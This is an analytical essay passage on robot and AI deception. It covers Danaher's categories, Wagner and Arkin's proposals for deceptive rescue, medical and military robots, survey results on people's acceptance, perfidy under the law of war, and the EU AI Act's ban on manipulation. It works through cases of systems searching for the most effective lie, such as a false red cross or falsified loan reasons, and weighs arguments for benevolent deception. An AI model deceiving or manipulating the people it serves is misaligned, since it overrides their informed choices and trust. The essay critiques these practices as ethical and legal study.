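The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell argue that robots sometimes ought to deceive. As Danaher explains their account, every conversation has standing norms, and truthfulness is usually the most important. A speaker deceives by breaking those norms for an ulterior end. If a friend asks what you think of his poem and you reply that he must have put a lot of work into it, you are being evasive without breaking the norms of a friendly chat. On this view, deception is acceptable when the ulterior end serves a greater good that outweighs the norm.

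It is difficult to justify deception by appeal to a greater good, because every deceiver can name one. Danaher proposes asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for a more handsome man to send. A robot that tells a patient she needs more tests may be serving her health or its manufacturer's income, and she can't tell which from the message.

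Danaher also distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. A robot can misrepresent the outside world, pretend to have a capacity or feeling it lacks, or hide one it has. He considers hiding the most serious, and gives the example of a robot that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. If the robot has become a companion, with a shared history and signs of affection, he calls this betrayal. An appeal to the greater good should then not excuse it so easily, just as it would not easily excuse a friend's betrayal.

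The chatbots with hidden incentives fit this category because they concealed a goal they had. But a user does not become friends with a program in one conversation about fitness trackers. For advisers, a better basis for protection is the legal duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client or a trustee owes a beneficiary, which Danaher also mentions. This duty depends on the adviser's role, not on whether a machine can be a friend. Danaher points out that such duties now cover only a narrow range of professions, so legislators would have to extend them.

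### The panicking victim and the trauma patient

Besides the rescue robot that deceives a panicking victim, Wagner and Arkin suggest a medical robot that deceives a patient with acute trauma to get the patient to cooperate. They add that a helpful robot's goals would not normally conflict with a patient's.

The case for lying to the victim in the earlier example, who prefers a blocked corridor to the safe stairs, is that there is little time, the alternative may be death, and the victim would probably approve an hour later. But a true instruction, such as "The corridor is blocked, take the stairs", may also work and takes no longer to say than a lie. Wagner and Arkin only suggest using deception this way and did not compare a lie with a firm true instruction. If the instruction got 70 people in 100 down the stairs and the lie got 72, the difference would do little to justify lying, especially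 given the damage to trust. The case for lying would be much stronger if the lie got 95 people down.

Which lie the robot tells also matters. "Your daughter is waiting outside" might work better than "the stairs are the quickest way", but a survivor whose daughter died in the fire would have good reason not to forgive it. A search that scores lies only by whether people take the stairs would not account for that difference.

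The trauma patient is a harder case. A conscious patient who understands the situation can refuse treatment, and lying to overcome that refusal takes away the choice that medical consent exists to protect. An unconscious patient can't be deceived. The argument for lying therefore applies only to a patient who is awake but too confused or frightened to decide. A robot that models cooperation can't identify such patients, because it counts both considered and confused refusals as failures to cooperate.

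Somebody else has to make that judgement, and it should not be anyone who gains from a compliant patient. A clinician with no stake in the result would be a better judge, and a relative might be too. Someone in the early stages of dementia could say in advance which comforting lies she would accept later. In a fire there is no time to consult anyone, including the people affected, so the robot's designers have to set the rule beforehand and should do so publicly.

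### What people accept

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's three categories on 498 people, who each read one story. The percentages in the table come from the published counts.

| Story | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Called it deceptive | Said that it was not justifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 55% | 6% |
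| A cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house | −74.6 | 73% | 36% |
| A robot shop worker complains of soreness that it can't feel | −39.3 | 55% | 23% |

On average, people approved of the only robot that told an outright lie about the world. Among those who gave a common justification for the lie, most mentioned preventing harm or sparing the feelings of the woman it lied to. Opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many people disapproved despite the favourable average.

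The results fit Danaher's view that hiding a capacity is the worst of the three kinds of deception, but they can't confirm it, because each kind was represented by only one story. The lie about the husband was kind, while the secret filming served someone else's purposes, so people may have been judging who benefited rather than the kind of deception. A better test would include a robot that lies to a patient for profit and one that hides a camera to protect her.

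In the story about the husband, the robot could not just ignore the woman, because she would ask again, and it could not feasibly consult her doctor every time. The story did not mention that the robot could say "Tell me about him", which is honest and might also have calmed her.

Danaher thinks a robot that seems to have feelings usually isn't deceiving anyone, because consistent behaviour is the best evidence we ever have of another's feelings. The shop-worker story doesn't really test this view, because readers were told that the robot had no feelings, while Danaher's argument is about people who have only its behaviour to go on. And as he says of similar research, such surveys describe people's attitudes rather than what those attitudes ought to be.

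### Ruses and perfidy

Wagner and Arkin had war in mind, where Arkin believes people accept deception most readily. He quotes Machiavelli, who found deceit detestable everywhere else but honourable in war. The law of war allows only some kinds of deception. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect his opponent, with the intention of betraying that belief.

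The hiding robot's muddy tracks are a ruse. They exploit the soldier's reasoning about where the robot went, and no rule of war prohibits leaving misleading tracks. If the robot raised a white flag to draw soldiers into the open so that its own side could shoot them, that would be perfidy. Painting a red cross on its door just to avoid a search would not meet the definition, because nobody is killed, injured or captured, but the Protocol separately bans misuse of the emblem.

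The line between false surrender and ruses such as false tracks protects a few signals on which lives depend. If soldiers learn that white flags are often false, they will shoot people who are really surrendering. The argument from general trust is most persuasive here, because both armies benefit when the signal stays reliable. An enemy who follows false tracks may lose a battle, but he can still surrender.

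That line would not constrain a signal search unless its designer built it in. Suppose soldiers follow false tracks 95 percent of the time and otherwise find the robot, while a red cross on the door keeps them out 99 percent of the time. If the payoff is 10 when the robot stays hidden and −10 when it is found, less 1 for making the tracks, the expected payoff is 8 for the tracks and 9.8 for the red cross. The search picks the red cross because soldiers reliably respect it.

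A fixed penalty for using the emblem would not reliably prevent the deception, because a large enough payoff outweighs it. A penalty of 5 lowers the emblem's value to 4.8, but if the robot becomes ten times as valuable, the red cross is worth 93 even after the penalty and the tracks are worth 89, so the search picks the red cross again. Removing unlawful signals from the list is safer, because then no payoff can lead the search to pick them. A system that composes its own messages has no such list, so it would need a separate check that recognises a false surrender in any wording.

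### Should researchers publish such methods?

Wagner and Arkin acknowledged that others could use their methods for "nefarious purposes". They published anyway because they assumed someone would eventually develop such techniques. They wanted professional societies to discuss rules for designers before deceptive robots became common. *Time* magazine listed the work among the best inventions of 2010, while other journalists called it foolhardy or a terrible mistake.

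The objection is that the research is dual-use, helping both people who want to deceive and people who want to prevent deception. Deceivers may also benefit sooner, since they need only one method that works, whereas defenders have to recognise many. The reply that someone else would have developed the technique is weak because it would excuse almost any publication, and if it is true, someone else would also have given the warning.

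A better defence is that publication has helped defenders. Dezfouli argued in a 2021 news release from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that his research would help people detect and avoid patterns open to misuse. George and colleagues later built their audit for steering by analysing adversaries like those he had described. This is only one example, and the audit is still unproven, but it would have been difficult to design without a published attack to study.

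The risk also depends on what researchers release. Wagner and Arkin's procedure needs someone to supply the signals and the payoffs, so the article alone gave little practical help to anyone who wanted to deceive. But they were also preparing to release software to encourage further work, which would have made the procedure easier to use. Releasing a trained adversary that can steer people without any adjustment is riskier still, and researchers could publish their method and results without releasing the adversary.

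The rules Wagner and Arkin asked for were slow to appear. Arkin wrote that there were "absolutely no guidelines" for researchers in the field. He repeated this in a later version, *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, and added that an initiative by the engineering association IEEE had begun to consider the question.

### Who is responsible when no person chose the lie?

Only 20 percent of the readers of Rosero and colleagues' filming story said that the robot alone had engaged in deception, and 111 of the 161 named the owner or manager of the house. In the other two stories, more than three quarters blamed only the robot.

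Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a robot cannot be responsible at all, because it does only what people have programmed or trained it to do. They apply this to Arkin's robots, whose deceptive behaviour people coded by hand. They also apply it to the robots that evolved false signals in Floreano and colleagues' experiment, because people still designed the arena and the measure of success.

Such deception is harder to accept when a program finds its message by searching through possible signals. We normally hold people responsible for what they intended or could have foreseen, but a program that compares a thousand messages may send one its designer never imagined. By that standard, nobody would be responsible for the lie.

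The gap is smaller than it seems, because a designer can foresee a kind of result without foreseeing each instance. Someone who puts false messages on the list, rewards the program only for sales and lets it run unchecked should expect it to lie whenever lying sells more. Sharkey and Sharkey similarly hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful deceptions they should have foreseen. Responsibility is less clear if the designer took reasonable precautions and the program found a way to mislead people that testing had not revealed. Even then, anyone who learns of the deception and leaves the program running is responsible from then on.

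A search can also leave better evidence than a human liar does of whether the deception was necessary. If it records the predicted value of every signal it compared, an investigator can see how well the best honest message was predicted to do. If the lie scored 9 and a true message scored 8.8, the operator would have trouble arguing that the lie was necessary. A neural network that produces messages directly leaves no such record, so its operator would have to test honest alternatives separately.

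Sharkey and Sharkey would place the burden of proof on manufacturers, as drug regulation does. For sensitive uses, such as the care of babies or vulnerable old people, they suggest prohibiting robots unless the maker shows convincing evidence of benefit. This would delay some useful robots, but people in these groups are the targets least able to notice a deception or consent to it.

### The European Union's ban

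Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative and deceptive uses of AI. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
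4. As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
5. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The second condition covers both wrongs described earlier, since a technique can be manipulative without being false. The third condition can be met by either objective or effect, so a company can't escape the ban just by saying it did not mean to distort anyone's behaviour.

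The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, says the prohibitions aim to stop AI from reducing people to "mere tools", which echoes Kant. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise describes the goal as protecting people's ability to decide for themselves. But the fifth condition requires significant harm, so a program that overrides someone's judgement without seriously harming anyone may conflict with the ban's purpose and still fall outside it. A well-meant lie that gets a victim out of a fire would normally fall outside it too.

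This ban has applied since 2 February 2025. An amending regulation that added further prohibited practices entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says that the new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026 and that the official guidelines of February 2025 don't cover them. Those guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

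The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide responsibility between providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it. A provider must not market a system that is reasonably likely to manipulate people in the prohibited way. The Commission's example is a general-purpose chatbot, whose provider should build in safeguards, restrict harmful uses and give users suitable information before release. Deployers must not bypass those safeguards. Releasing a system as open source doesn't exempt it from the ban.

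The Act partly exempts research. The guidelines allow studies of how people respond to deceptive stimuli from AI, provided that the system exists solely for research, so laboratory experiments like those of Dezfouli and colleagues would probably be lawful. The exemption would not cover testing an adversary on a real shop's customers, but the Act has separate rules for real-world tests, which require informed consent among other conditions. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exceptions, such as national security, also apply to the prohibited practices. The Act does not cover a robot built only for military use, like the one in the corridor.

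A hypothetical online lender illustrates how the conditions work together. Its AI system recommends loans and gives reasons. The lender fits a model to past customers' choices and then alters the reasons, as Li and Yin did, so that more people take a loan costing €4,000 more than another that would suit them equally well. The share of customers who choose the more expensive loan rises from 30 percent with genuine reasons to 45 percent with altered ones.

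The lender uses an AI system, and giving false reasons is a deceptive technique. The reasons are meant to inform the customer's decision, so falsifying them impairs that decision, and the program's scoring rule would be good evidence of the objective. If the selected reasons had been true but misleading, a regulator might have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative, which could be harder.

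The fourth condition looks hard to prove, because nobody can say which customers would have chosen differently. But at least a third of those who took the expensive loan (15 in every 45) would not have taken it if they had been given genuine reasons. Since the ban covers groups as well as individuals, a regulator could argue that this comparison is enough.

The outcome then depends on harm. An extra €4,000 could be significant for a household that is already struggling to repay, so the ban would probably apply. If the expensive loan cost only €20 more, the harm to any single customer probably would not trigger the ban. With a million customers, though, the lender would still gain €3 million from the 150,000 who switched. The Act mentions significant harm to a group, but its wording doesn't settle whether many small losses add up to it. Even if they don't, the lender would still be subject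 to consumer, data-protection and liability law, which, according to the Commission's guidelines, continues to apply to practices that Article 5 does not prohibit.
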